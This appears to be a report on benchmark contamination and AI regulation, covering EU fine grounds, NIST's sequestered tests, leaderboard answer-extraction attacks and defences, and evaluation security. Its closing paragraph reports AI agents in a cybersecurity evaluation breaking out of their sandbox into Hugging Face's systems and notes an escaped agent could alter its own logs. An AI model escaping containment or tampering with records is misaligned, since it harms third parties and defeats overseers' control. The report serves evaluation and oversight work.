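Besides fining developers, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out in September 2026 (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine. He expects such orders to be more common than large fines in the first year. Losing the EU market for a few months could easily cost a large developer more than €60 million, but the Commission is unlikely to recall a useful model over a contaminated benchmark unless the contamination had hidden a serious danger.

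### What a fine could legally rest on

The Commission cannot currently fine a developer merely for training on test questions, because the AI Act does not forbid it. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so breaking one of its commitments does not in itself infringe the Act. To impose a fine, the Commission would need one of the grounds in Article 101.

The first ground is an infringement of the Act's own provisions. Relying on a contaminated test might breach Article 55, but the Commission would have to prove both that the test was contaminated and that a competent developer would have avoided the contamination or discarded the result.

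The other grounds for a fine concern obstruction. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request for information, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a requested measure. These grounds may be more useful against contamination. If the Commission asks in writing whether a test was in the training data, a developer that trained on it must either admit it or risk a fine for a misleading answer. A whistleblower could later prove the answer false with a single document, and the Commission would not have to determine how much training on the test had raised the score.

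China's recommended standard does not forbid training on the question bank. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If the chance of proving a false statement is 5%, the expected penalty for making one is at most $50,000, which is far too little to deter a large company by itself.

A regulator that cannot deter training on known questions can instead test models on questions that developers have never seen.

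### NIST's sequestered tests

NIST's voluntary scheme from July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), tests models on secret data. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers contribute an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit a model, which NIST tests on that data in a "sequestered", or isolated, environment.

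NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three tests so far. They measure how well a model reads data from quantum devices (641 trials), checks images of variants in the human genome (10,000 trials) and recognises public safety events in pictures (3,000 trials). NIST planned to begin evaluations in August 2026. The overview lists only one example model, so it is too early to judge how the scheme works with commercial developers.

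Anyone who accepts the evaluation plan and a participation agreement may take part. NIST tests models in the order it receives them, as capacity allows. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the agency protects submitted data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

NIST also posts the results of every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it. This rule would prevent a developer from testing 27 versions and publishing only the best, as Meta could on LMArena. A developer could still learn something about the hidden questions from each published score, and the road map mentions no limit on how many models one organisation may submit.

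### What repeated scores reveal

Suppose a secret test has 1,000 questions and a developer submits 100 models. If the developer chose all 100 before seeing any scores, a standard result in *The Ladder*, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, limits how misleading the scores can be. The chance that at least one score differs from the model's true ability by more than *ε* is at most

2*k* exp(−2*ε*²*n*),

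where *n* is the number of questions and *k* the number of submissions. Setting this chance to 5% gives an *ε* of 0.064, or about 6.4 percentage points. For a single submission it is 4.3 points, so the other 99 make surprisingly little difference.

The limit no longer holds if the developer uses each score to design the next submission. Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then answers each question the way most of those sets did. Each of these sets has slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the majority vote combines these small advantages into a high score, even if the attacker understands none of the questions.

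In the worst case, the error grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of questions. For 100 submissions and 1,000 questions, this is about 0.32, which suggests an error of around 30 points. But the theorem leaves out a constant factor, so the real error could be quite different. By a rough calculation, the attack would score about 57% after 100 submissions and 71% after 1,000, compared with 50% for honest guessing.

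A developer of language models would find this harder because it submits a model instead of a list of answers, and cannot easily change the model's answer to one hidden question without affecting others. In Kaggle's contests, where people submitted lists of answers, repeated testing usually inflated scores by less than a point. The worst case matters mostly when a developer deliberately tries to extract the answers.

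Blum and Hardt propose publishing a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the developer sees the old score again. With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 71%, a developer whose model scores 71.6% still sees 71%, while one whose model scores 72.4% sees a rounded 72%. Random answers rarely improve the best score by that much, so most submissions reveal nothing. A second version sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new results and the previous best.

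Under this rule, the error grows no faster than the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. Ignoring constants again, that is about 0.17 for 100 submissions and 0.21 for 10,000. Because 0.17 is only moderately better than 0.32, the guarantee matters most when there are many submissions. In simulations with 4,000 hidden answers, the attack gained far less under this rule than under Kaggle's ordinary scoring.

Developers could get around the rule by opening several accounts, as Baidu did with ImageNet. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy under this rule grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so 30 accounts would require about 30 times as many. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that compares each submission with the scores already on the ranking, whoever submitted them.

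A regulator that only decides whether to approve a model can reveal even less by replying just "pass" or "fail". Every reply before the first pass is then the same, so the developer could have planned the whole series of attempts in advance. The limit of 6.4 points therefore applies even to a determined attacker, provided nobody else leaks information about the test. Allowing ten attempts instead of 100 would lower the limit only to 5.5 points, whereas using 4,000 questions instead of 1,000 would halve it. However, an honest developer whose model fails learns nothing about what to fix.

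### New questions and unreadable ones

Regulators can also replace the questions regularly. If every submission faces new questions, earlier scores reveal none of the next test's questions, although a developer may still learn what kind to expect. But someone has to write the new questions, and scores from different rounds are comparable only if the questions are equally hard. The rebuilt ImageNet test showed that matching difficulty is hard even for a careful team. Exam boards often reuse some questions to compare difficulty between rounds, but those are the most likely to leak.

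In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) propose publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but cannot learn from. When a model processes a question, it stores intermediate numbers for each token in a "key-value cache", which it uses to produce the answer. Training needs the words themselves, so the organisers would run each question through a reference model and publish the cache, a further set of numbers for the last token, and the correct answer in plain text. A web crawler could collect these files, but a model trained on them would have no question to connect with the answer.

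Every model uses different internal numbers, so an evaluator would have to translate the files from the reference model to the model under test. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers connected parts of different models with little loss of performance. Their position paper does not test their own scheme as a whole. In a regulated test, even a small translation error could push a model below the pass mark for reasons unrelated to its ability.

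The files may also reveal the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues mention attacks that recover the original text from a cache, though these work less well on many current models. An easier attack for someone with the reference model may be to load the cache and ask the model to repeat the question, which could work if the model behaves as though it had read the question. The organisers could keep the reference model private, as the paper suggests for sensitive data, but then everyone has to trust them to encode the questions correctly.

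Storage is a smaller problem. For one older model, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 gigabytes, which compression might reduce to 350 megabytes. The method is also poorly suited to long conversations and tests of agents, where each step depends on what the model did before, and many of the most important safety tests are of this kind.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public, so anyone could examine them. A secret test with similar faults might keep good models off the market for years, because developers would see only that they had failed and could not show that the test was wrong.

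CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends sharing records of a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest hidden. Such records helped with SWE-bench, where some tasks gave models access to later versions of the software that contained the repair. Outsiders could check how much this had affected the ranking because the benchmark's organisers had published the records of past tests. If an evaluator cannot share any records, CAISI suggests that it at least publish the test conditions and explain how it looked for cheating.

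Everyone also has to trust the organisation that holds the questions, which proved difficult with FrontierMath. A government agency has fewer commercial conflicts of interest, but it may buy models from the companies it tests, and its employees may later work for them. A regulator could have several groups write questions separately, so that no one person could leak the whole test.

Testing a model on the developer's own servers exposes the questions to the developer, and a promise not to store them is about as hard to check as a promise not to train on them. If the developer hands over the model, it must trust the evaluator with its most valuable property. Al-Lawati and colleagues consider this often infeasible for commercial models, and warn that the cost of private testing can put contributors to open models at a disadvantage. A secure computing environment that neither side fully controls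 could protect both the questions and the model, but would take more work to set up.

Agents pose a further risk because they can act during the test. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline, and in cybersecurity tests it lets agents install software but visit only approved sites. Evaluators should also keep the answers on a computer that the agent's machine cannot reach. Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the environment's boundary separately from the agent's own records, since an agent that has broken out might be able to alter those records.
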